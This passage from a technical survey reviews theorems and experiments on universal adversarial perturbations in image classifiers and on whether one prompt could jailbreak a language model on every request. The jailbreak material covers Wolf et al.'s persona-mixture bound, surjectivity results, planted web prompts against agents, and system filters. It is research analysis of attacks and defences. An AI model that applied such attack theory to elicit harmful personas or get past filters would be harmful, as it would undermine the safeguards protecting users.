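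Dohmatob and colleagues studied this form for classifiers that use the sign of a function f, with an attacker who wants to turn positive inputs negative. They call V viable, with parameters α and δ, if projecting the unit gradient of f onto V leaves a length of at least α for at least 1 − δ of the positive inputs. Let m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which approximates the distance from x to the boundary. Suppose that the gradient is at least β long at every positive input and changes by at most θ over the distances in question. The share of positive inputs that V can fool is then at least

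P( m(X) ≤ (α − θ/β) ε ) − δ.

For a linear classifier, θ is zero, so an attacker confined to V needs a perturbation 1/α times as long. If we assume only that the gradient varies smoothly, a similar bound holds for small enough ε, with αε/2 in place of (α − θ/β)ε. In the other direction, the share is at most P(m(X) ≤ αε) if f is convex and the projected gradient is never longer than α.

In the random two-layer networks considered earlier, for example, the shared vector u accounts for about 0.7 of the gradient's length at a typical input, so the line through u is viable with α ≈ 0.7. This is why the universal perturbation there was about 1.4 times as long as the tailored one.

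A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space is viable with α ≈ √(k/d). Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack on ImageNet classifiers that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of roughly 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6 percent of the time. For a subspace of that size, α is about 0.1, so perturbations within it need to be about ten times as long as unrestricted ones.

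An attacker with access to gradients can do better by using directions that many inputs' gradients share. If the top k of these directions account for a share s of the total squared length of the unit gradients, the subspace they span is viable with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²). For example, if ten directions account for 90 percent, projecting onto their span preserves at least half of the gradient's length for at least 86 percent of inputs.

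A viable subspace doesn't by itself provide a single vector, because the attacker still chooses v after seeing the input. By the flat-boundary theorem, when the normals fill m dimensions evenly, a vector shared across inputs has to be about √m times as long as perturbations tailored to each input.

Dohmatob and colleagues criticize the curvature conditions in the 2017 theorems as hard to check in practice, because they refer to the closest boundary point for each input. They also object that the theorems guarantee a universal perturbation only within a subspace that is aligned with the gradients everywhere. The second criticism applies to the flat-boundary theorem but not the curved-boundary one, which places no condition on the normals. Viability is also an alignment condition, but it allows exceptions, and researchers can estimate it from a sample of gradients.

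Dohmatob and colleagues computed gradients at 1,000 images and used the top direction of those gradients as a universal perturbation on separate test images. The fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation's length, and it stayed above their lower bound for LeNet on handwritten digits, with and without adversarial training, and for a larger network on CIFAR-10. Their theorems on neural networks apply only to networks whose weights are random in every layer but the last, and to two-layer networks in lazy training. They leave fully trained networks and classifiers with more than two labels as open problems.

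### Universal perturbations use different features

The geometric theorems describe boundaries but not what in a network makes them line up. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations without using labels or decision boundaries at all. For a small v, the output of a hidden layer changes by about J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's first derivatives at x. They looked for the vector that maximises the combined size of these changes over a batch of images:

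maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q, with the largest change to any colour value held fixed.

For most of their experiments they set q to 10. With a batch of 64 images and the 2016 limit of 10 per colour value, the best vectors had fooling rates of 60 percent on VGG-19, 52 percent on VGG-16 and 44 percent on ResNet50, measured on 50,000 images. A batch of 16 images was enough to reach a fooling rate of 56 percent on VGG-19. The 2016 loop needed roughly 3,000 images to reach similar rates.

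Layers near the input generally gave better perturbations than later ones. The patterns look like the images that most strongly activate a network's edge detectors, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbations work by adding spurious edges. A network applies the same early filters to every image, so noise that disrupts those filters will probably disrupt the classification of most images. On this account, the boundaries are correlated because the computations behind them share their first steps.

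Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations differ from tailored ones in several ways, which would not be expected if a universal perturbation were just a compromise among tailored ones. Using a ResNet-18 network and ten broad ImageNet classes, they computed perturbations of both kinds that push images towards a chosen class. Magnified tailored perturbations look like noise, whereas universal ones contain recognisable fragments of the target class, such as dog and cat heads or car outlines. When they cut random patches from a universal perturbation and tested each one alone, the most effective patches were also the easiest to recognise. Shifting a tailored perturbation by more than eight pixels cut its success rate to 10 percent, no better than chance, while universal perturbations still worked to some extent after a shift.

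In another experiment, Park and colleagues measured how much information about the classes each kind of perturbation carries. They gave every training image a random new label and added a perturbation towards that label, so that only the perturbations linked images to labels. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. The network reached 74.5 percent accuracy when the perturbations were tailored to each image but only 23.2 percent when they were universal. Universal perturbations evidently exploit far fewer of the subtle patterns that help with classification than tailored ones do.

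This fits poorly with the flat-boundary account, in which an attacker builds a universal vector from the same normals that tailored perturbations follow. It fits the curved-boundary account better, because in that account the universal vector can be nearly perpendicular to every normal. However, Park and colleagues studied only perturbations aimed at a chosen class, whereas the theorems count any change of label as a success.

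The difference appears as soon as a perturbation has to work on a few images at once. When Park and colleagues computed each perturbation to work on two images, the accuracy of the network trained on the results fell from 74.5 to 57.1 percent. Accuracy was 34.3 percent with 16 images and 21.8 percent with 32. Using similar images hardly helped. Accuracy was 23.9 percent when the images all came from a single class, and 27.1 percent when they came from a single subclass, such as one breed of dog.

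## The view that gradient training creates a shared adversarial direction

Many settings of a network's weights can classify the same training data perfectly, but training reaches only some of them. Some theorists propose that gradient descent supplies the missing premise by favouring networks in which one direction is adversarial for nearly every input, even when the data would allow a much more robust network. The theorems on random networks neither support nor refute this proposal, because they concern weights that training has changed very little or not at all.

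### What gradient training converges to

Gradient flow is an idealised version of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps, which makes it easier to analyse. A training method has an implicit bias if it tends to reach solutions with some property that its objective doesn't require.

Take a two-layer ReLU network with output

N(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where the sum runs over the neurons and the sign of N(x) is the network's answer. Each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The usual loss functions for classification never quite reach zero, so after the network gets every example right, larger weights still reduce the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their proportions settle. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and then Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved that under gradient flow the proportions converge to those of a KKT point of the maximum-margin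 problem,

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where θ is the list of all weights and biases. The problem asks for the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side with an output of at least 1. A KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as the slope of a smooth curve is zero at its lowest point. The slope can also be zero elsewhere, and a KKT point need not be an optimum.

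For a linear classifier, a larger margin means a larger distance between the training examples and the decision boundary, so this bias should improve robustness. But in a network with a hidden layer, small weights don't guarantee a distant boundary, and favoring them can bring the boundary closer to the examples.

The KKT conditions also determine what each neuron looks like:

wⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ vⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢ.

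Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on example i and 0 if it isn't (or a value between 0 and 1 if the neuron is exactly at its threshold). λᵢ is never negative, and is zero unless example i lies on the margin, with yᵢN(xᵢ) = 1. So every neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. In neurons that raise the output (vⱼ > 0), positive examples enter with a plus sign and negative ones with a minus sign, and in neurons that lower the output the signs are reversed.

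Let S = Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of all the examples weighted by their labels. If the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, the weight vector of every active neuron that raises the output points partly along S, and that of every active neuron that lowers it points partly against S. A step along −S therefore changes the contribution of all these neurons in the direction the attacker wants, and S doesn't depend on which example the attacker starts from.

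### One vector for every training example

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, turned this into a theorem. It takes m training examples of length √d in d dimensions, with at least a fixed share of each label. If p is the largest inner product between two examples, ignoring sign, then m may be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Under these conditions, every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point has a vector z, a positive multiple of S, with

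‖z‖ of order √(d/m),

such that subtracting z from any positive example makes the output −1 or lower, and adding z to any negative example makes it 1 or higher. The number of neurons doesn't matter, and neither do the starting weights, as long as gradient flow brings the loss to zero.

The proof first shows that every training example lies exactly on the margin, so each positive example starts with an output of 1. Subtracting z from a positive example doesn't increase the contribution of any neuron that raises the output, and it makes the neurons that lower the output subtract at least 2 more in total. The output therefore falls to −1 or below.

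Vardi and colleagues construct a far more robust network for the same data, with one neuron per example. For instance, with d examples, each of length √d along its own coordinate axis and half of them labelled positive, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Each neuron switches on only for its own example, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 can flip the classification of any example.

A second network uses the weights xⱼ/d and no biases. It gives the same outputs on the training data with smaller weights, so it does better on the maximum-margin objective. But every example is at the threshold for activating all the other neurons. Let z be 4/d times the sum of the negative examples. Adding z to a positive example raises the activation of each of the d/2 neurons that lower the output from 0 to 4/d, so the output drops from 1 to −1. The same z works on every positive example, and its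 length is 2√2, or about 2.8, in any dimension. By comparison, the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50 when d = 10,000.

For random points on the sphere, the limit on m allows only √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions. A multiple of the label-weighted sum, with length well below √d, still flipped the network's classification of every example on or near the margin, a group that included at least 92 percent of the examples. Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed this length. Both the tests and the theorem cover only training examples.

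### New inputs from the same clusters

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to fresh inputs. Their data come from k clusters, each a Gaussian cloud around a centre of length √d, where d is the input dimension. The centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. All inputs in a cluster have the same label, and each label applies to at least a fixed share of the clusters. The training set needs only about k ln²(d) examples, enough to include some from every cluster, and can be much larger than d.

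They prove that, with high probability over the training set, every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. Let z be a suitable positive multiple of Σ y⁽ʲ⁾μ⁽ʲ⁾, where μ⁽ʲ⁾ is the centre of cluster j and y⁽ʲ⁾ is its label. This z has length of order √(d/k), and subtracting yz from nearly any new input x with label y flips the network's answer. A network also exists that is just as accurate but withstands perturbations of order √d.

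With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the robust network withstands perturbations of length on the order of 100, while gradient flow leads to networks that fail under perturbations of length on the order of 10. These are only orders of magnitude because the theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of √(d/k). Its conditions are also strict for these values of d and k. Even if the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, a typical input has to lie within about 0.25 of its cluster's centre, while the centres are 141 apart.

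The robust network has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron silent for inputs from other clusters. Near any input, only one neuron is active, so the output responds only to changes along that cluster's centre. For comparison, Frei and colleagues consider the linear classifier with weights

w = (1/d) Σ y⁽ʲ⁾μ⁽ʲ⁾.

Its output at each centre is also small, about 1 or −1, but it responds to changes along all k centres at once. Its weight vector has length √(k/d), so a perturbation of length √(d/k) is enough to reach the boundary. Networks at KKT points aren't linear, but the proof shows that they are just as sensitive to all the clusters.

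The same data can be classified accurately without this weakness. When the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d. The result therefore differs from the theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples, which hold for any classifier on suitable data. However, the clusters are so well separated that a linear classifier can also label them correctly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their result also holds with many more clusters, when no linear classifier would work.

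Because z depends only on the clusters and their labels, the same perturbation works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could produce from such data, whatever its width or starting weights. The theorem therefore predicts that the perturbation transfers between these networks as well as across inputs. It doesn't cover networks with more layers or different training data, so the failure of jailbreak images to transfer between vision-language models doesn't contradict it.

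### The sign depends on the class

In both theorems, the attacker must subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, so z is a universal direction but not necessarily a universal perturbation. Neither theorem covers the image perturbations of 2016, which were applied with the same sign to every image and used on classifiers with 1,000 labels.

A one-sided attack targets inputs that all have the same label. If that label is positive, adding the single vector −z turns nearly all of the network's answers negative. Jailbreaks are also one-sided, but the theorems cover only vectors added to the inputs of two-layer networks, not text typed into a chatbot.

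### Feature averaging

Before anyone had proved what these networks look like inside, Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured a simple answer. Each neuron learns the average of the cluster centres in one class and never learns to tell those clusters apart. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of the conjecture for ordinary gradient descent with small steps and small starting weights. After a finite number of steps, the network is close to a multiple of

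f(x) = max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x),

where S₊ is the sum of the centres in the positive class and S₋ the sum in the negative class.

If the centres are exactly perpendicular, the effect of the shared vector is easy to calculate. Start at the centre of a positive cluster, where f = d, and subtract t(S₊ − S₋). With k₊ positive and k₋ negative clusters, the output becomes

d(1 − tk₊) − dtk₋ = d(1 − tk).

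The network's output reaches zero at t = 1/k, when the perturbation has length √(d/k). No perturbation tailored to that centre can be shorter, because S₊ − S₋ is the direction in which this network's output can fall fastest. The best universal direction is therefore as efficient as the best tailored perturbation at every centre. In such a network, per-input vulnerability at the centres implies universal vulnerability to a one-sided attack of almost the same length.

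The proof by Li and colleagues requires the dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters, that would mean roughly 10²⁰ dimensions. They say their conditions may not be the tightest possible, and they found the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. They also found it when they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of an image classifier to tell the groups apart. The neurons for each group aligned about equally with all five of its classes.

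Feature averaging can be only part of the explanation in full-sized image classifiers. If it were the whole explanation, universal perturbations would be about as long as those tailored to a single image, but the ones found in 2016 were many times as long. The search did not look for the shortest universal perturbation, so the true gap may be smaller. But if the gap is nearly that large, something other than a shared direction makes each photograph so easy to attack.

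### When training leads to robust networks

Because the weakness comes from training, changing the training can reduce it. Li and colleagues train the network to predict the cluster instead of only the class, and prove that each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre. Summing the cluster probabilities within each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible.

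Detailed labels don't guarantee this outcome, since Li and colleagues describe another network that classifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss and still fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). Gradient descent avoids that solution, so its implicit bias, which harms robustness with two labels, improves it with k labels. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten labels were more accurate under attack on a two-class task than networks trained on only two. But those attacks were tailored to each image, so the experiments don't show how much harder a universal attack became.

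Min and Vidal proposed changing the neurons instead of the labels. Their polynomial ReLU multiplies a neuron's usual response to an input of length 1 by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens the responses of neurons that average several centres. For example, with p = 3, a neuron that points at one centre keeps its full response to that centre, but a neuron that points at the average of 12 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 1/√12 with each of them, so its response to each is multiplied by 1/12.

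In a second paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that this is enough for tight clusters with perpendicular centres, scaled here to length 1. No accurate classifier can withstand perturbations of length √2/2, about 0.71, because the centres are only √2 apart. With p > 2 and small starting weights, gradient flow finds a network that comes close to this limit without training on adversarial examples. The proof assumes squared-error loss and equal numbers of examples from each cluster. In their simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, but an ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer version, a network with a different standard activation function and a linear classifier were not.

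Even a classifier at the limit has a universal perturbation for one-sided attacks. It assigns each input to the nearest cluster centre, so adding a slightly scaled-up negative centre to any positive input makes that negative centre the nearest. This perturbation is just over 1 long, compared with 0.71 for the best tailored one. On this kind of data, better training makes the shared perturbation longer but doesn't remove it. A defender still gains a lot, because ordinary ReLU networks fail at lengths of order 1/√k, or about 0.22 for k = 20 clusters.

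The internal representations of large networks may form something like tight, perpendicular clusters, although such clusters are an idealisation of raw photographs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate cluster structure in the representations of pretrained networks to build classifiers with guaranteed robustness.

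### Slow convergence and other optimizers

The KKT theorems describe where gradient flow ends up after infinite time, but real training stops long before that. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies this delay in a tiny ReLU network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. Here the implicit bias improves robustness, because it moves the decision boundary towards 0, the most robust position. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps of gradient descent. Halving the distance reached after a million steps would take about a trillion steps.

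Slow convergence weakens any prediction that relies on the KKT limit, whether of robustness or of a shared weakness. It doesn't affect the feature-averaging theorem, which applies after a finite number of steps but requires small starting weights.

Developers of language models mostly use Adam or its variants, which scale each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that Adam's implicit bias depends on how the learning rate (the overall step size) changes during training. If the rate falls fast enough, Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the size of the largest weight. With a constant rate, it has no such fixed bias in linear networks (those without ReLU) with more than two layers. Each run instead maximises a margin whose weighting depends on the run's history, and different starting weights can lead to different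 final directions on the same data.

This removes a premise of the argument that one perturbation works on every network trained on the same data, because different runs no longer have to satisfy the same KKT conditions. Each run of a deep linear network still produces a direction that is universal across inputs, because the network computes a linear function of its input, but the direction may differ between runs. For networks with curved boundaries, the effect of Adam's bias on robustness is unknown. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) lists it as an open question for both Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer.

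## The view that language models can be steered by one prompt on every request

A language model reads its instructions and the user's request as a single stream of text. If p is a prompt and x a request, the reply is G(p·x), where p·x is p followed by x. Fixing p turns the model into a function of x alone. For example, "Translate the following into French" selects a function that works on any sentence. "Answer whatever follows" describes a function of the same kind, and any prompt that selected it would be a universal jailbreak.

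A model can have a universal jailbreak without being vulnerable to small perturbations tailored to each input. Suppose that no suffix of ten tokens or fewer ever makes a model comply, but one text of 10,000 tokens makes it comply with everything. The model is universally vulnerable if prompts can be 10,000 tokens long, but isn't vulnerable even per input if they are limited to ten. Instead of starting from small perturbations, the argument needs a premise about which functions prompts can select. Several theorems supply one, but they cover different models and put their quantifiers in different orders.

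### Prompts as programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can run any program that its prompt contains. With Γ for the transformer, φ for a computable function and π for a prompt, the theorem has the form

∃Γ ∀φ ∃π ∀x: Γ computes φ(x) when it reads π·x.

Because ∃π comes before ∀x, the same prompt has to work for every input, however long. A universal jailbreak needs this order too.

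The proof constructs a transformer that acts as an interpreter. The prompt lists instructions for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones, such as "move left on tape A" or "jump to instruction 12 if this digit is 1". The transformer carries them out one by one and records each step in its output, so that it can work out the state of the tapes later. A fixed decoding rule then extracts the answer from the record. Qiu and colleagues point out that the transformer can't have memorised every function, since there are infinitely many. The prompt can't list the answers either, since there may be infinitely many inputs.

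This theorem gives a jailbreak if φ is a function that answers every request. Such a function is computable, because a language model without refusal training is a program that computes one. But Γ contains none of the information needed to answer requests, so the prompt would have to contain that whole program. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the prompt would be about 14 gigabytes.

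The theorem also shows only that some transformer can be completely controlled by its prompt. Qiu and colleagues designed that transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention. Their result shows that the transformer architecture allows such control, but not whether any chatbot can be controlled this way.

### Prefixes as lookup tables

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, needed much less machinery. They used one attention head, a component that compares the current token's vector with other vectors and returns a weighted average of the information they carry. Their prompt is a prefix P, a list of vectors placed before the input. For continuous functions f on a sphere, the order is

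∃ head ∀f ∀ε ∃P ∀x: ‖h(P, x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε,

where h(P, x) is the head's output and ε the permitted error.

Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the full proof, shows how the prefix does this. Each prefix vector stores a location pₖ on the sphere and the value f(pₖ) that the function takes there. The head returns approximately

Σ e^(λ pₖ·x) f(pₖ) / Σ e^(λ pₖ·x),

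an average of the stored values that gives most weight to the locations nearest x. A larger λ concentrates the weight further. The prefix therefore works like a lookup table that interpolates between its entries, and a more accurate approximation needs a longer table but not a larger head.

The table can get extremely long. For a sphere of dimension m, where m is at least 8, the proof's bound on its length grows as

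ε^(−10 − 14m − 4m²).

When m = 8, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 10¹¹⁴. Petrov notes that the bound may not be tight.

Despite the word "pretrained" in the paper's title, its authors constructed the weights, and Petrov considers them unlikely to arise from training on real data. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, partly answer this objection. They replace "there is a head" with "for almost every choice of random weights":

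for almost every W, ∀f ∀ε ∃P ∀x: the output is within ε of f(x).

Their network has one attention layer and is untrained. They start from a standard statistical method that estimates f(x) by averaging known values of f, weighted by a bell curve centered at x. For the network to imitate this method, each prompt vector has to produce the right attention score for every possible x. This requirement is a set of linear equations in the vector's entries, which almost surely has a solution when the network weights are random.

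The required prompt length depends on d, the number of dimensions along which the inputs actually vary. If f has a bounded slope, the error bound for a prompt of n vectors shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many vectors when d = 10, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many when d = 100.

So a network doesn't need special weights to be steerable in this sense. But a random network has learned nothing, so the prompt again has to supply the entire function. Chatbots also have many layers, which this theorem doesn't cover.

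Anyone who types text into a chatbot faces another obstacle, because these prefixes consist of continuous vectors, most of which correspond to no token. Hsu and Lai's prompt vectors also grow in magnitude as the approximation improves, and Petrov observes that the normalisation layers of real models typically prevent such growth.

Petrov replies that a sequence of ordinary tokens can encode one continuous vector, with more tokens giving more precision. That works only if the model decodes the sequence back into the vector, another property that somebody would have to build in. Qiu and colleagues avoid the problem because their prompts are already strings of tokens, but they rely on a hand-built model. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), lists prompting for discrete functions as a subject for future research.

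Petrov also proves that a prefix can't change how an attention head divides its attention among the tokens of the user's own text. In small transformers, this limit made prefixes fail at a simple task that required a new pattern of attention, but they easily brought out skills that the model had learned in training. The limit therefore gives little protection against jailbreaks, since a jailbreaker usually wants an ability that the model already has.

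### A component that always misbehaves

A theorem that uses the model's own abilities comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts and assume that it is a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) for some behaviour, such as politeness.

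Any distribution splits into two parts somehow, so the substance lies in two further conditions. After every possible prompt, sentences from P₋ must have an average score of at most γ, a fixed negative number. The two components must also stay distinguishable, which means that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average, however long the text s already is. The theorem then has the form

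for every model and behaviour with such a split, ∀ε ∃s: the average score after s is below γ + ε.

The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. Once the model has read s, the odds that its next sentence comes from P₋ are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A text that is much likelier under P₋ than under P₊ can overcome a tiny α. Because the ratio grows exponentially with the number of sentences, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

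(1/β) (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

With α at one in a million, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives an attack length of four sentences, rounded up. Cutting α to one in a trillion raises this only to seven. A fixed prompt that tells the model to behave well also lengthens the attack, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln(n)/β more sentences.

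Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. They couldn't extract its components, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used that in place of P₋. When they prompted the original chatbot with sentences sampled from the copy, it became disagreeable after about three, close to what their fitted values of α and β predicted. For the version of the model that hadn't yet been trained as a helpful assistant, β was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. However, disagreeableness is a mild fault, and the experiment didn't involve requests that the model was trained to refuse.

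The theorem concerns the first sentence that the model writes immediately after the prompt s, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work when a request x comes between s and the reply. The request multiplies the odds of P₋ against P₊ by P₋(x|s)/P₊(x|s). If no request lowers these odds by more than a factor of eᶜ, then adding c/β sentences to s offsets the reduction, and one prompt works before every request.

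This gives the order ∃s ∀x only because the assumption already contained it. The calculation relies on a single component that misbehaves after every prompt, and therefore after every request. If one component helps only with weapons and another only with hacking, the theorem provides a prompt for each subject. Inferring that one prompt works for both would repeat the earlier quantifier shift, with behaviours in place of inputs.

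The theorem also requires the model to have a component that keeps misbehaving. A chatbot that complies with 1 percent of forbidden requests at random, whatever text precedes them, has no such component, so the theorem doesn't apply and no prompt makes the chatbot more likely to comply. Wolf and colleagues conclude that an alignment method is unsafe against adversarial prompts if it makes a behaviour rarer without removing it. That follows for behaviours that come from a persistent persona (a consistent character that the model can play), but not for every occasional behaviour.

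### An input for every output

A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked which network architectures are surjective for almost all settings of their weights, meaning any exceptions take up zero volume in the space of settings. They argue that training is random enough that it would hardly ever end at such an exception.

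| Building block | Surjective for almost all weights? |
|---|---|
| Any continuous layer with pre-layer normalisation | Yes |
| Two-layer network with leaky ReLU, if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input | Yes |
| Linear attention (attention without the exponential) | Yes |
| Ordinary attention on its own | No |
| Network with ordinary ReLU on its own | No |

A leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers, while an ordinary ReLU sets them to zero and so leaves some directions out of reach. Pre-layer normalisation matters most, because modern transformers use it around every layer. It rescales a layer's input to a bounded size, applies the layer, and adds the original input back:

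g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x.

The normalised vector LN(x) is bounded, so f(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M. Reaching a target y means finding an x that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side sends every point of the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 to another point of the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required x. Stacking surjective blocks gives a surjective network, so the result extends to whole transformers in the style of GPT. With G for the network, the order is

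for almost all weights, ∀y ∃x: G(x) = y.

The input may therefore be different for each output. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a program that only repeats its input is surjective, since it produces any text when given that text, yet no prompt would make it answer a single question. Surjectivity, like per-input vulnerability, concerns each target separately, so it doesn't imply that any two targets share a prompt.

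The theorem has other limits when applied to jailbreaks. It assumes the attacker can choose continuous vectors instead of tokens. It also treats all output positions at once, while a chatbot generates one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. Jiang and Haghtalab say that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to text attacks on such chatbots. However, they found an input for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, whose final layer decoded to a 38-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. GPT-2's training data can't have included the article, so the sentence must have come from the chosen input.

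### What the attacker has to supply

If an attacker must already know the forbidden answer to construct the prompt, they learn nothing from the model, as in the earlier example of asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage. The surjectivity argument has the same weakness when the harm lies in the information, because the attacker must specify the output y in full. Petrov raises this objection against his own theorems and those on Turing completeness. Anyone who can write the whole function into a prompt could compute it without the model.

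Jiang and Haghtalab reply that an attacker may need to control only the beginning of the answer. A model that has started to agree tends to continue, and the continuation can contain information that the attacker lacked. The opening can be nearly the same for every request, which makes a shared prompt more plausible. But different requests may still need different prompts to produce the same opening, so a shared prompt might not exist.

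Petrov also replies that a prompt spelling out the whole behaviour can be a real attack on an agent, meaning a model that browses the web or operates software for a user. Someone who plants a long prompt on a web page may know exactly what harmful action to request but still need the agent to carry it out, because the agent has access that the attacker doesn't.

Prompt length is a more serious problem for the theorems in which some prompt can produce any given function. There are at most Vᴸ prompts of L tokens from a vocabulary of V, and each selects one function. For 1,000 requests, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of compliance and refusal, so with V = 50,000 some patterns need prompts of at least 65 tokens, however the model works. This minimum grows with the number of requests, so a model with a fixed input limit can't be steered to every function of arbitrarily long inputs. Petrov suspects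 that even the best trained models fall short of strict universality, and adds that limited numerical precision would make his constructions fail on very long inputs.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a construction that needs considerably fewer prompt tokens. However, it relies on a less realistic model, a specially built eight-layer transformer whose first layer uses an unusual activation function.

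But a jailbreaker needs only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of compliance, "comply with all 1,000 requests", and its description is short if the model can already answer them. Counting arguments therefore rule out complete control by short prompts, but not a short universal jailbreak. A proof that very long prompts give complete control is also little reason to expect a short universal jailbreak.

The objection from length applies less to Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because its prompts use what the model has learned. They suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. However, the length the theorem guarantees to be sufficient grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For this length to reach 1,000 sentences with β = 5, α would have to be about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰. If a chatbot contains one persona that complies with everything and stays easy to distinguish, a practical length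 limit won't prevent prompts from eliciting it. The theorem can't establish whether trained chatbots contain such a persona.

### Filters around the model

All of these theorems concern a model on its own, but Rando and colleagues point out that people who study commercial chatbots often have to analyse a whole system, with processing before and after the model. If a filter blocks certain outputs, the system never produces them, so it isn't surjective even if the model is. An input filter can also reject prompts that are too long or too unlike ordinary writing, as many of the prompts in these proofs would be.

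Jiang and Haghtalab accept this distinction. They take surjectivity as evidence that safety training is insufficient as the only defence, and they contrast safety training with filtering. But a filter can also make mistakes, and Qiu and colleagues' theorem covers every computable function, including functions with harmful outputs that a particular filter misses. To jailbreak the whole system, a prompt must both steer the model and get past the filter, and none of these theorems proves that such a prompt exists.

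## The view that universal vulnerability can be removed on its own

Geometry, training and prompting may explain why many networks have universal perturbations, but they don't show that every network must have them. Some researchers think developers can train away universal vulnerability even if nearly every input still has a tailored perturbation that fools the network. If they are right, the gap between the two kinds of vulnerability depends partly on how the network is trained. A single perturbation never fools more inputs than tailored ones do, so defending against it can't be harder. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this defense is much easier, although the first attempt at it mostly failed.

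### Training on a fixed set of universal perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to harden VGG-F, the network on which their attack had its highest fooling rate, 93.7 percent. They computed ten universal perturbations for it and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten, picked at random, to about half of the images. A new universal perturbation of the same maximum size still had a fooling rate of 76.2 percent on the retrained network. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0 percent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2 percent.

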